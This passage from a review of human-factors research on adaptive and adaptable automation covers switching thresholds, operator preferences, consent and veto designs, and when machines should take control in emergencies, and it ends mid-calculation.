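An accurate trigger can still cause repeated control shifts if the help changes the measurement that controls it. Suppose a system turns on an aid when the operator's measured workload is above 60 on a 100-point scale, and turns it off below 60. The task produces a workload of 70 by hand and 50 with the aid. At 70 the aid comes on, which lowers the workload to 50, so the aid goes off and the workload returns to 70. Control keeps shifting between the operator and the system although the task has not changed. Morrison warns that frequent cycling is particularly likely when a trigger responds to small changes in task demands or workload.

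The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for turning the aid on and off. If U is the upper threshold, L the lower one and r the reduction in workload that the aid brings, the aid will not switch itself off as long as

U − L ≥ r.

In the example, r is 20, so the lower threshold should be 40 or less. The aid then stays on at a workload of 50 and goes off only when the task itself has become easier. The gap should be wider still to allow for random variation in the measurements and for the lingering workload that Rowan found. If turning the aid off temporarily adds 5 points, that alone could push the workload back over 60 and turn the aid on again. Lowering L to 35 would prevent this.

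A gap between the thresholds works properly only if the aid helps. Kaber's air traffic system had such a gap, which could keep the analysis table on the screen even when the table was adding to the student's load.

The other common remedy is a minimum duration for each state, like the lock on the forced handover in Vogl's software. This limits how often control can shift but does not remove the cause. With a single threshold of 60 and a minimum of 30 seconds, the aid in the example would still go on and off once a minute as long as the task stayed the same. A minimum duration also prolongs any mistaken shift.

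Cabrall and colleagues required a longer period of attention to end the backup than of distraction to start it. This kept blinks and brief glances from switching the steering back and forth, but the 1.5-second requirement also let the rapid glancers go undetected. Parasuraman and colleagues avoided oscillation by allowing only one shift per mission and never withdrawing the automation. Their favourable results therefore apply to a system that can only add automation, and don't show what happens to awareness when the system can also remove it.

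## Do people prefer to control the switching themselves?

Melman's drivers were almost evenly split between the steering button and automatic switching, and most of Cabrall's preferred a car that took over the steering unasked. So people don't always want to control the switching. It is hard to say when they do, because studies of preference measure at least four different things:

- Liking is how satisfied people are with a system, or which of several they rank first.
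- Perceived control is the feeling of deciding what happens. Questionnaires often call it autonomy.
- Trust is the expectation that the system will help, in a situation where it might not.
- Acceptance is agreeing to use the system. The best evidence of it is what people do when they are free to refuse.

These can diverge. Someone may trust an automatic gearbox and use it every day, yet enjoy driving more with a gear stick.

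### A robot that sets its own speed

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) reports one experiment that measured liking, perceived control and trust. Each participant assembled one simplified gearbox alone and then four with an industrial robot arm. The robot held each gear while the participant fitted a shaft and bearings. It then placed the parts in the housing and inserted eight screws, which the participant fastened from below.

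The groups differed only in how the robot's speed was controlled. In the static group, it stayed at 65% of the maximum. In the adaptable group, it started at 65%, and participants could press buttons to set it to 30%, 65% or 100%. In the adaptive group, a camera tracked the participant's head and hands. The robot ran at full speed when they were more than 75 cm from its gripper, slowed in proportion as they came closer, and stopped when they were within 25 cm. The division of tasks never changed, so this was a mild form of control shift, much like the steering settings.

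The table gives averages over the four gearboxes, except for perceived adaptivity, which participants rated once at the end. Flow is the feeling of being absorbed in an activity, and g is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Values of g above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Measure | Static (10 people) | Adaptive (6) | Adaptable (11) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
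| Flow (1 to 11) | 4.68 | 8.46 | 6.91 | Adaptive above static (g = 1.73) |
| Task demands (1 to 7) | 1.70 | 1.83 | 2.52 | Adaptable above static (g = 0.86) |
| Robot's time per gearbox | 446 s | 320 s | 381 s | Adaptive below static (g = 3.90) and adaptable (g = 1.07); adaptable below static (g = 1.23) |
| Perceived adaptivity of the robot (1 to 5) | 1.50 | 3.67 | 2.42 | Adaptive above static (g = 3.63) |

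The adaptable group reported significantly more autonomy than the static group. The adaptive group's autonomy ratings were about as high, but with only six people the difference from the static group was not significant. The adaptive group rated the work process as suiting them significantly better than the static group did, with the adaptable group in between. Satisfaction with the collaboration, perceived safety and the robot's perceived intelligence did not differ significantly, although safety ratings tended to be lowest with the adaptive robot. Trust rose over the session (g = 0.91), with no significant difference between groups.

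The paper's title is a reply to "Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation", a 2022 article in which Gloria Calhoun, one of the Air Force drone researchers, argued for leaving authority with people. Berretta and colleagues lean toward adaptive automation because the adaptive robot improved flow and fit compared with the static one, did not make the work more demanding, and was the fastest. They suggest that people with speed buttons have to keep checking whether the speed is right, which interrupts their absorption in the job. They limit their conclusion to simple, repetitive work.

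The evidence for the title's claim is thin. The adaptive and adaptable groups did not differ significantly in flow or fit, and the advantage in flow over the static group could be anywhere from small to very large (95% confidence interval for g: 0.29 to 3.18). The team also excluded four of its 31 recruits for failing a check on whether they knew how the robot's speed was controlled. If any of the four were in the adaptive group, the six people left in that group were the ones who had noticed the robot adapting to them.

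The adaptive group clearly beat the adaptable group only on robot time, which is weak evidence about who should be in control. Both robots had the same top speed, so the adaptive one could not have been faster than an adaptable one set to full speed and left there. Most people in the adaptable group sped the robot up early on. The gap probably comes from the slower speeds that some people kept, and perhaps from stoppages over misplaced parts, which the log also counted.

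The higher demands in the adaptable group were not necessarily a drawback either. Berretta and colleagues had participants rate the demands on a seven-point scale from "too low" to "too high", with "exactly right" in the middle. All three groups found the work too easy, but the adaptable group came closest to "exactly right". The gap between the adaptable and static groups also shrank from about 1.1 points on the first gearbox to 0.3 on the fourth.

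Initial trust tended to be highest in the adaptive group. The team attributes this to people expecting more of an adaptive robot, but according to the published procedure, participants rated their trust before they learned how their robot would behave. The groups may have differed from the start, which is a risk in any comparison of groups this small.

Acceptance was not part of the experiment. Each person worked with only one version of the robot, so nobody could choose between them.

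### Workers who divided the tasks themselves

In *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (2023), Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues did let people compare two ways of dividing a job with a robot. The 25 participants, most of them production workers, were employed by an Austrian electronics manufacturer, and the job came from their own company. It had 18 steps, 13 of which either the worker or the robot could do. In one run, workers dragged each of those 13 steps to themselves or to the robot on a screen before they started. In the other, the experimenters had already assigned all but four of the 18 steps to the robot.

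Eighteen of the 25 participants preferred dividing the tasks themselves. Participants felt more in control and more competent when they did, much as people who set their own level of automation in Sauer's process-control experiment felt more confident. They were also more satisfied with how the tasks were divided, but no more satisfied with the execution or the result, and they rated their collaboration with the robot as better when the division was fixed. Mistakes may have contributed to these ratings, since participants made five that needed someone to intervene when they had divided the tasks, compared with one under the fixed division.

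Allocating the tasks themselves did not raise workers' overall workload, but they reported more physical demand because they kept more of the steps. They tended to keep the checking and comparing and give the robot the handling. Some did not want a robot to allocate tasks because it lacked experience of production. This objection is more about the robot's judgement than about wanting control, and a robot that allocated tasks well might overcome it.

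The experiment compared letting workers choose the division of work with giving them a fixed one, and the division didn't change during a run. It therefore doesn't show whether these workers would have preferred choosing to a system that adapted to them. They may also have disliked the four leftover steps more than having no say. Giving each worker a division that a colleague had chosen could separate these two explanations.

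Earlier experiments had found the opposite preference. According to Schmidbauer and colleagues, Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied when the robot assigned some or all of the tasks, and Munzer and colleagues found that people preferred a semi-autonomous robot to one they had to instruct at every step. Schmidbauer's team notes that Gombolay's participants came from a university and had no stake in an assembly line, whereas the factory workers were judging their own workplace.

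The effort of deciding and the consequences of a poor decision may explain as much as the choice of participants. Gombolay's participants had to plan for themselves, a robot and a human assistant, and Munzer's had to give an instruction for every action. The factory workers made their decisions before starting and had no targets for speed or quality, so a poor division of the work had little effect on them. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* describes a study in which teams were significantly faster when the robot allocated the work. Gombolay's own explanation is that people will give up their preferences if doing so makes the team work more smoothly.

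Having control can also make work easier when exercising it takes no extra step. Van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, had 20 people and a robot place coloured tiles in opposite rows of a board. When the person led, they filled their slots in any order and the robot matched each tile. When the robot led at a similar pace, the person had to match the robot's tiles. People who led rated the work as less demanding on all five workload scales and placed a tile every 6.8 seconds, compared with every 7.5 seconds when the robot led.

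Choosing the next slot was part of placing a tile, whereas the speed buttons in the gearbox experiment added a separate decision. People who led also didn't have to watch the robot, because the board showed them which colour went where. This could explain some of the difference in workload. The leader never changed during a run, so the result supports giving people control over their own work but doesn't show that they should control the switching.

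### Does losing authority put people off?

The argument that people will resist adaptive automation starts from theories of motivation that treat autonomy as a basic need. By this reasoning, a system that starts its own control shifts takes decisions away from people, so they feel less in control. They therefore like and trust the system less, and eventually avoid using it. Calhoun's article lists a loss of acceptance among the dangers of adaptive automation.

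The gearbox experiment casts doubt on the idea that people feel less in control when the system initiates changes. Participants with the adaptive robot reported about as much autonomy as those with buttons. Berretta and colleagues suggest that people who understood the rule could control the speed indirectly, by moving closer or further away. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, describes a pursuit task in which subtle guidance from an AI system improved performance and made people feel more autonomous. People may not feel a loss of control when they can predict and influence the changes a system initiates.

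Having less control made people like the system less in some experiments but not in others. It did in the Li experiment, though the machine's confusing criteria for switching may have been the reason. Cabrall's drivers disliked having to steer when they were distracted, but most liked having the car steer for them at those moments. People object to shifts that they don't understand or that give them work at a bad time, and they seem much less bothered by shifts that relieve them of work.

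Robots that move close to people can also make them uneasy. In *A vision-based closed-loop framework for adaptive ergonomic human-robot collaboration*, people trusted and accepted a self-adjusting workstation more than a fixed one and felt about equally safe with both, but some still worried when the robot came close or moved unexpectedly. Munzer's participants found the semi-autonomous robot more helpful but were more afraid of it. These people did not reject the system's initiative as such, so making its movements easier to predict might help them more than giving them control over the switching.

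However, the workstation study compared an adaptive system with a fixed one, and Cabrall's drivers had no button to switch control themselves. These results show that people can accept changes the system starts, but not that they would choose them over changes they start themselves.

### What people say and what they do

Asking people which level of automation they want is easier than giving them control, but their answers may not predict their behaviour. In *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), a study from Oklahoma State University, 45 people worked with a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at five levels, from manual to fully automated. They spent six minutes at each level, in random order. The automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, depending on the group. Only the automatic tracking failed, and an on-screen indicator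 showed each failure.

After each level of automation, participants said which level they would have moved to if they could choose. Those who had seen the system fail repeatedly said they would go lower. But performance generally improved with more automation, and this improvement did not depend significantly on reliability (p = .905 for all measures together). This suggests that many who wanted less automation would have done worse with it. However, with about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a real drop in the value of unreliable automation.

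The participants never got the level they asked for, so they did not have to do the extra work themselves or see their scores change. The study therefore measured stated preference, not acceptance. The experimenters also scheduled the levels in advance, so the participants were reacting to automation that sometimes failed, not to a system that determined when to switch.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, found a different pattern when people had real control. Seventeen US Army aviators worked with a similar set of tasks in trials of about five minutes. They could automate any task whenever they liked, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Neither their trust ratings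 before the experiment nor those after each trial predicted how much they used it.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. A difference between 70% and 90% is harder to notice in five minutes than a system that fails half the time, and 17 people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use. The aviators who generally trusted automation more also reported more trust in this system, so the questionnaires measured a real difference among them, but that difference didn't determine whether they switched the automation on. The type of task mattered more, as aviators chose to automate tracking and fuel management more often than communications or monitoring.

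Greater use of the automation was associated with higher task scores but not with lower workload ratings. Aviators who judged the automation by how much easier it made their work might therefore have seen little reason to use it.

### Does having a choice improve performance?

Even if people like having a choice, it may not help them. It might help, though, if people pay more attention to information they have asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. On each trial, the student chose one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission after seeing a recommendation that was right 80% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the system gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. A fuller one also showed how the system scored each vehicle, so the student could check its reasoning.

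Students worked with each display fixed and also in a condition where they could choose between the two on every mission. When they had the choice, they asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as harder. But having the choice made them no better at telling good advice from bad than they were with either fixed display.

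Having a choice had small and inconsistent effects on other measures. Workload was higher with a choice in the first experiment but not in the second. In the second, students trusted the system more when they could choose than when they had only the basic display, but no more than when they always had the fuller one. The extra trust may therefore have come from the information rather than the choice.

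The first experiment was a weak test of whether choice helps, because the fuller display did not make students more accurate even when they always had it. Choosing between two equally useful displays can't improve accuracy much. In the second experiment, the fuller display seemed to help students who used it in the last of the three blocks, but having the choice still brought no detectable benefit. Because the students chose what to see rather than who did the work, the results are only indirect evidence about control shifts.

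*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* seems to offer more direct evidence against giving people a choice. Thropp and colleagues had 36 students distinguish short lines and tones from longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. These students could choose to work alone, get the machine's opinion after answering, let the machine answer and veto its mistakes, or use a mixture of the last two. Another 32 students had to use either the second opinion or the veto throughout. The fixed groups generally scored higher, and the team concluded that people perform better without a choice.

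That comparison is across two separate experiments. The scores for students who could choose include answers they gave before seeing the machine's, while the scores for the fixed groups include only final answers. The scores are d′ values, which are zero for guessing and rise as people get better at telling targets from non-targets. For final answers about the lines, students with a choice averaged 1.25 when they also had to judge the tones. The fixed groups averaged only slightly better, at 1.37 for lines across both easier and harder conditions.

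Both groups did far worse on the lines than the machine. A machine that correctly classifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets has a d′ of about 2.6, so students could have roughly doubled their score by picking the veto level and never using the veto. Students lost more by preferring their own judgement to the machine's than by having a choice of level. Thropp and colleagues warn that the control operators want may not match the control they need, and the scores for the lines support this.

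### Who wants control

The same study tested whether the preferred level of automation depends on attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. It screened 303 students with a questionnaire and drew half its participants from the lowest quarter of scores and half from the highest. For an imaginary detection task, low scorers wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work and high scorers 61.5%, a small but significant difference.

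The tendency was similar in the actual task. Low scorers spent 44% of their time at the veto level, compared with 29% for high scorers, but the relationship between attentional control and the chosen level was not significant overall. The abstract of *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* describes the two as inversely proportional, a stronger claim than the data support. A larger sample might confirm a relationship, since extraversion seemed to influence the choice of level in Kidwell's drone experiment.

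Students used the veto level 41% of the time when they had to judge both lines and tones, and 30% of the time when they had only one kind to judge. This is some evidence that people ask for more help when they are busier, but the double task always came last, so practice or tiredness could also explain the difference.

People can differ greatly even when no questionnaire predicts how. Across the two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, 33 of the 161 students never asked for the fuller display and 16 asked for it on every mission. An average preference describes neither group well. A designer could fit a system to its users by letting them try several arrangements and recording both what they choose and how well they do with each. A trait questionnaire predicts their choices only weakly and may not predict their performance at all.

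## Can the system propose a change and the operator keep the last word?

A system can propose a control shift and leave the decision to the operator. The system monitors for the right moment, so the operator doesn't have to, and the operator can refuse a shift that seems wrong. Whether this works depends on how much effort the decision takes and whether the operator has the time and information to make it properly.

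### Four ways to share the decision

Two designs besides consent and veto move the operator's decision earlier. People can agree in advance on the conditions under which the machine will take over a task, or the operator can start a named plan that covers many later control shifts.

| Design | When the operator decides | What the operator has to do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
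| Consent | At each proposal | Read it, judge it and answer | The task stays where it was |
| Veto | At each announcement, before it is too late | Notice it, judge it and stop it if it is wrong | The shift goes ahead |
| Authority agreed in advance | Before the work starts | Foresee when the machine should act, and remember the rule | The shift goes ahead when the conditions arise |
| Named plan | When starting the plan | Choose a plan, fill in details and watch for events it doesn't cover | The machine carries on with the plan |

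A veto design saves the operator little time over a consent design if the operator checks every proposed shift. Suppose a system proposes 20 shifts an hour, each takes 3 seconds to judge and 1 second to answer, and the operator would accept 18 of them. With a consent design, where silence means no, the operator spends 60 seconds judging and 18 seconds agreeing. With a veto design, where silence means yes, the operator spends the same 60 seconds judging and 2 seconds refusing. The total falls only from 78 seconds to 62, and it would fall much further only if the operator stopped checking.

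The naval system in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* has four levels of support. The machine independently assesses every radar contact, including those the crew is working on. At the lowest level, the crew can look up this assessment. At the next, the machine alerts them when its assessment differs from theirs. At the third, the machine acts on its own assessment but tells the crew, who can intervene. At the fourth, it takes over entirely. The designers call the second level "consent", though it is closer to a second opinion than a consent design. They adjust the crew's workload by changing how many contacts the machine handles, so a crew could in principle hand over routine traffic and keep a suspicious aircraft for themselves.

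The same system has triggers that people could authorize in advance. With one of them, the machine steps in if a contact comes within a set distance of the ship and the crew still hasn't identified it. If people have accepted this rule beforehand, nobody has to answer a prompt when it applies, which matters most in emergencies that leave no time to ask. But they have to foresee the circumstances, because a distance that suits the open sea might cause constant interventions near a busy port.

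In Playbook, a concept from Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, the operator delegates work by naming a plan. The name comes from team sports, in which someone calls a play and the players know their parts. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, applied this approach to a control station for several military robots. The operator picks a mission template, such as reconnaissance or a search for roadside bombs, and must supply some of the details. Either the operator or the automation can supply the rest, so an operator with time can specify what each vehicle should do, while a busy one can give only the main points.

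The operator starts the plan, so the automation is adaptable at the level of the mission, but the machine may start many smaller control shifts within the plan. The operator can therefore make one decision in a quiet period instead of answering a series of prompts in a busy one, which avoids the penalty for delay in Kirlik's autopilot model.

Freedy and colleagues describe a design but have no results from it. They say an earlier experiment with a robot version of capture the flag partly validated the approach, but they warn that delegation could raise workload or slow switching between tasks. Their planned test mission includes an obstacle in the road, a lost radio link and a mechanical failure. A plan may not cover these events, and an operator who gave only brief instructions would have to work out what the robots were doing before changing the plan.

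### Suggested and imposed handovers

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared suggesting a control shift with imposing it. Twenty-four US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, worked on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in four 10-minute blocks. The team had modelled 192 combinations of tasks and given each a workload score. The software used these scores and the scenario file to predict workload five seconds ahead, without any physiological measurements. It chose the task whose automation would reduce workload the most when the score rose above an upper threshold, and a task to return to the aviator when the score fell below a lower one.

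In two blocks, the software suggested the change by turning a switch red or green, and the aviator decided whether to follow the suggestion. In the other two, the software made the change itself, and the aviator could neither prevent nor undo it. The team also varied whether aviators had a panel that showed their estimated workload and the thresholds and let them adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions. The automation's target score was 85% on tracking and 80% on the other tasks, about as good as a novice or slightly better.

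The awareness scores in the table come from freeze probes and run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Suggested, panel hidden | Suggested, panel shown | Imposed, panel hidden | Imposed, panel shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Perception | .51 | .60 | .62 | .66 |
| Comprehension | .85 | .82 | .70 | .57 |
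| Projection (anticipating what comes next) | .36 | .54 | .21 | .72 |
| Communications score | 61.7 | 76.7 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Vogl and colleagues recommend that the system suggest handovers and impose them only in emergencies. They would show the panel only in training, in quiet periods or on request.

The first recommendation has better support than the second. Comprehension was higher with suggested handovers (p < .001), but one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated since the last freeze. Aviators who had flipped the switches themselves could remember doing so, whereas the others had to notice each change. The result is good evidence that being asked improves mode awareness, but weaker evidence that aviators understood the rest of the situation better. Perception was higher with imposed handovers (p = .020), perhaps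 because considering suggestions took attention away from the displays.

Aviators also did much better on the communications task when the software only suggested handovers (p < .001). Some of this advantage may have come from handing the task to a machine with a target score of 80%, well above what aviators scored when they had no choice about handovers.

The imposed condition was extreme because operators could not refuse, reverse or start a shift. The experiment therefore can't show whether the system needed to ask first or whether an override switch would have been enough.

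Suggesting handovers did not noticeably raise aviators' workload. NASA-TLX scores ranged from 59.9 to 62.2, and neither these scores nor the ratings during the task differed significantly. Aviators may have kept the effort low by ignoring some suggestions. The workload model's estimates varied far more between aviators with suggested handovers (standard deviations of 8.3 and 8.5) than with imposed ones (1.2 and 1.6), possibly because some aviators followed most of the suggestions and others declined them.

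The case for hiding the panel is much weaker. Vogl and colleagues conclude that showing it raised workload (p = .002) and made multitasking less efficient, but their averages indicate the opposite. They reversed the sign of all performance scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload. With the original signs restored, as in the table, aviators multitasked more efficiently and responded better to warning lights when the panel was shown. The panel had a significant effect on only these two of the ten workload measures. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the team read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better.

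The projection results have a similar problem. The team's summary reports better projection with the panel hidden, but aviators scored significantly higher with the panel shown (.72 and .54) than without it (.21 and .36; p < .001). The results section doesn't explain the discrepancy. It describes a composite score that counts projection negatively and was higher in the hidden-panel blocks, which agrees with the averages and not with the summary. The projection scores may not mean much anyway, because one question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, and those prompts came every 30 seconds.

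Comprehension was better with the panel hidden, but the evidence doesn't justify hiding it by default. Doing so would also conflict with *Teaming with Technology*, the meta-analysis that links healthier trust to changes people can see and quickly override.

The team's conclusion that suggested handovers increased trust depends mainly on where aviators looked. Their trust ratings hardly differed between suggested and imposed handovers. With imposed handovers, they spent more time watching the fuel task while the machine was doing it. This watching time was the only individual trust measure that differed significantly (p = .049). The team interprets the extra watching as distrust, but it was sensible when the machine made mistakes and could return the task at any moment.

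Clamann's air traffic experiment adds some support for asking first, since people also did better when the computer suggested a shift than when it imposed one. In both experiments, the alternative was a system that took over without asking.

### Making the operator choose

A proposal can be a gentle reminder, or it can require an answer. In 2011, Sauer and colleagues published an experiment that compared different degrees of pressure. They trained 60 people for four hours on AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft cabin, and tested them for another four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. One group had a free choice of automation level, one had a prompted choice, and one had a "forced choice".

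"Forced" means something different here than in the Army study. All three groups had explicit control over the automation, so a forced choice apparently meant that operators had to choose a level, not that the system imposed one.

All three arrangements helped operators cope with the noise, partly because they chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had small advantages over the other two, perhaps because having to decide prevented operators from staying at one level out of habit, which Sauer and Chavaillaz later found to be common. The experiment had no group with fixed automation, so it can't show how much being able to choose helped operators cope.

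These operators asked for more help under stress, unlike Montgomery's students, who did not automate more when their task became harder. Noise is stressful but doesn't add tasks, so it may leave people more attention for choosing a level of automation than a harder task does. AutoCAMS is also slow enough that a prompt is only a minor interruption, but the same prompt could be much more disruptive for someone steering by hand.

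### Agreeing to the wrong thing

Operators can refuse a bad proposal only if they recognise it as bad. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the machine's proposed action or to intervene. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the machine go ahead.

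*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction or be impossible to follow, as when a pilot is told to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out a clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

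Changing the runway in the flight computer can cause this kind of conflict. Olson (2001) writes in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that some flight computers then delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers expect the pilot to keep to those restrictions. A pilot who checks the computer sees the correct runway and has no particular reason to look for missing restrictions. People who check only for what they expect can notice a missing action, but they easily overlook an extra one, such as this deletion.

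Making consent easier can make it less informed. One version of the cockpit system loaded clearances directly into the flight computer and the autopilot controls, so pilots didn't have to enter them. Pilots with this system knew less about the state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice the error in a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft started to climb, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand had probably given pilots a chance to compare it with their current one.

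Olson reports that even among pilots who opened a page with the information they needed, nearly a quarter missed the error because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's mistakes. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. A second crew member would not necessarily help, since both pilots tend to understand the situation in the same way and catch relatively few of each other's errors.

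Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control had poorer detection, as one might expect, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is less obvious, since distrust should make people check more carefully. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well and didn't know what to check.

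These pilots were agreeing to particular actions, not to a change in who did the work, so the results apply only indirectly to control shifts. But operators deciding whether to hand over a descent also need to know how the automation will fly it. Operators may consent even less carefully in daily use than the pilots did in the simulator. The experimenters put a conflict into every descent, whereas operators who receive mostly sensible proposals have less reason to examine the next one.

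Tatasciore and colleagues note that showing people more of a system's reasoning usually helps them use its advice accurately, but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. Checking the advice also takes time. In an early Air Force drone experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they were verifying an imperfect aid's proposals. Requiring operators' consent can therefore use up the time that automation was supposed to save, unless they approve proposals without examining them.

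### Stopping a shift in time

In Olson and Sarter's survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, respondents strongly preferred designs that needed their consent to act, mainly because they wanted to keep control. When time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical, their preference moved towards designs that acted unless vetoed.

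The preference for vetoes under time pressure is understandable but risky, because time pressure also made pilots in the simulator miss conflicts. With a veto design, a proposal takes effect even if the pilot never sees it. A consent design requires the pilot's approval first, though a pilot in a hurry may give it without thinking.

A veto works only if the operator can finish three steps before the shift does harm. If n is the time it takes to notice the announcement, j the time to judge it, s the time to stop the shift and T the time available, then

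n + j + s < T.

Suppose a system announces a control shift ten seconds ahead. An operator who is busy with a radio call notices after six seconds, then needs three to judge the shift and two to find the right switch. The veto comes a second too late, though a less busy operator would have had plenty of time.

Noticing can take far longer than six seconds. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, entered the wrong radio beacon into the flight computer, and the aircraft turned almost back the way it had come. Olson reports that the crew took nearly a minute to realise this, and the aircraft later hit a mountain. The case shows how long a crew under time pressure can overlook even a large change, although it did not involve a veto design, because the crew had given the instruction themselves.

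In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots tried to continue down. The crew noticed that something was wrong but did not work out that they had to disengage the autopilot, and its design at the time did not let them override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

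More than three quarters of the override problems in one survey of pilots that Olson cites involved reprogramming the automation, not taking manual control. A veto button that only stops a shift may therefore not be enough if the operator then has to tell the machine what to do instead. Many pilots in the 206-person survey found overriding too difficult, but many found it too easy. If an override is too easy to trigger, the operator can cancel the automation's help by accident and may not realise that the task has come back.

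### How much to leave to the operator

Calhoun's 2022 article argues for adaptable automation and also for hybrids, which combine the operator's authority with some initiative from the system. An experiment from Calhoun's laboratory tested a hybrid, although it concerned a display rather than vehicle control.

Drone operators often have to switch from one aircraft's camera to another's, and an abrupt switch can leave them disoriented. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid that showed the change as a flight. The view rose from the first camera's position to a point about 12,000 feet above the second drone, then moved down into the new camera's view. In the automatic version, the view from above lasted two seconds. In the other version, operators could look around from above for as long as they liked and pressed a button to continue. The results favoured letting operators control this stage. But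 operators with the button could take more than two seconds, and Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that a longer automatic pause might have worked just as well.

Calhoun's team found that participants did worse when two linked tasks had different levels of automation. Operators with authority over the levels can still create this mismatch, either by setting the levels themselves or by accepting a proposed change for one task and declining it for the other. A named plan could prevent this by setting the levels of linked tasks together.

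The advantages of a hybrid also depend on how often it proposes a change. A prompt removes only part of the work of deciding that burdened Bailey's students, because operators still have to judge each proposal. If the system made fewer proposals and each covered a longer period, operators would have more time to examine them. A poorly worded or badly timed prompt would take up more of that time.

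Designers also have to decide what silence means, because the busiest operators are the least likely to answer. The naval researchers expected an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of asking for a change, and the same could happen with answering a prompt. Suppose a proposed shift is right with probability p, brings a benefit B if it is right and does harm C if it is wrong. If nobody answers, going ahead is better on average than waiting when

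p × B > (1 − p) × C.

If nine out of ten proposals are right, the system should treat the operator's silence as approval as long as a wrong shift does less than nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The surveyed pilots were more willing to accept veto designs for less critical tasks, which fits this rule. Wrongly taking over a routine gauge usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. The harm from a wrong change in the flight path near the ground may be hundreds of times the benefit of a right one. In that case, even a system that is right 99% of the time should wait for an answer if it safely can.

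## When should a machine take control without asking?

A system can wait for the operator's answer only while waiting is safe. When an engine fails during take-off or the car ahead stops suddenly, the operator may have only a second or two to respond. If the machine waits for permission, a crash could happen before the operator answers.

The usual rule in aviation is that the human must have final authority over the automation. Charles Billings and David Woods are its best-known advocates. One argument is that people responsible for an aircraft's safety need the power to decide what it does. Another is that designers can't foresee every situation, so someone has to be able to overrule the machine. Strictly applied, the rule forbids even veto designs, because the machine acts if the operator does nothing.

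Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that this rule is wrong for some emergencies. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) point out in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that someone can understand a situation perfectly and still run out of time. They doubt it is wise to blame that person just because he or she had full authority.

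The time available varies a great deal. These figures come from Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*:

| Emergency | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Engine failure close to the take-off decision speed | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds before impact |
| Airliner's mid-air collision warning | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, with a response expected within 5 |
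| Airliner's most urgent terrain warning | 20 to 30 seconds before impact |

On airliners, pilots respond to the last two warnings themselves. More time does not guarantee the right response, though. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew descended despite its warning system's instruction to climb.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

An example with invented numbers shows how time affects the choice. Suppose a sensor reports a hazard that is real with probability 0.3. A crash costs 100 and a needless intervention costs 5. If the machine acts at once, and its action always prevents the crash, the only cost comes from false alarms:

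0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

If the machine only gives a warning, the cost comes from real hazards to which the person responds too late. With r as the probability of a response in time, the expected cost is

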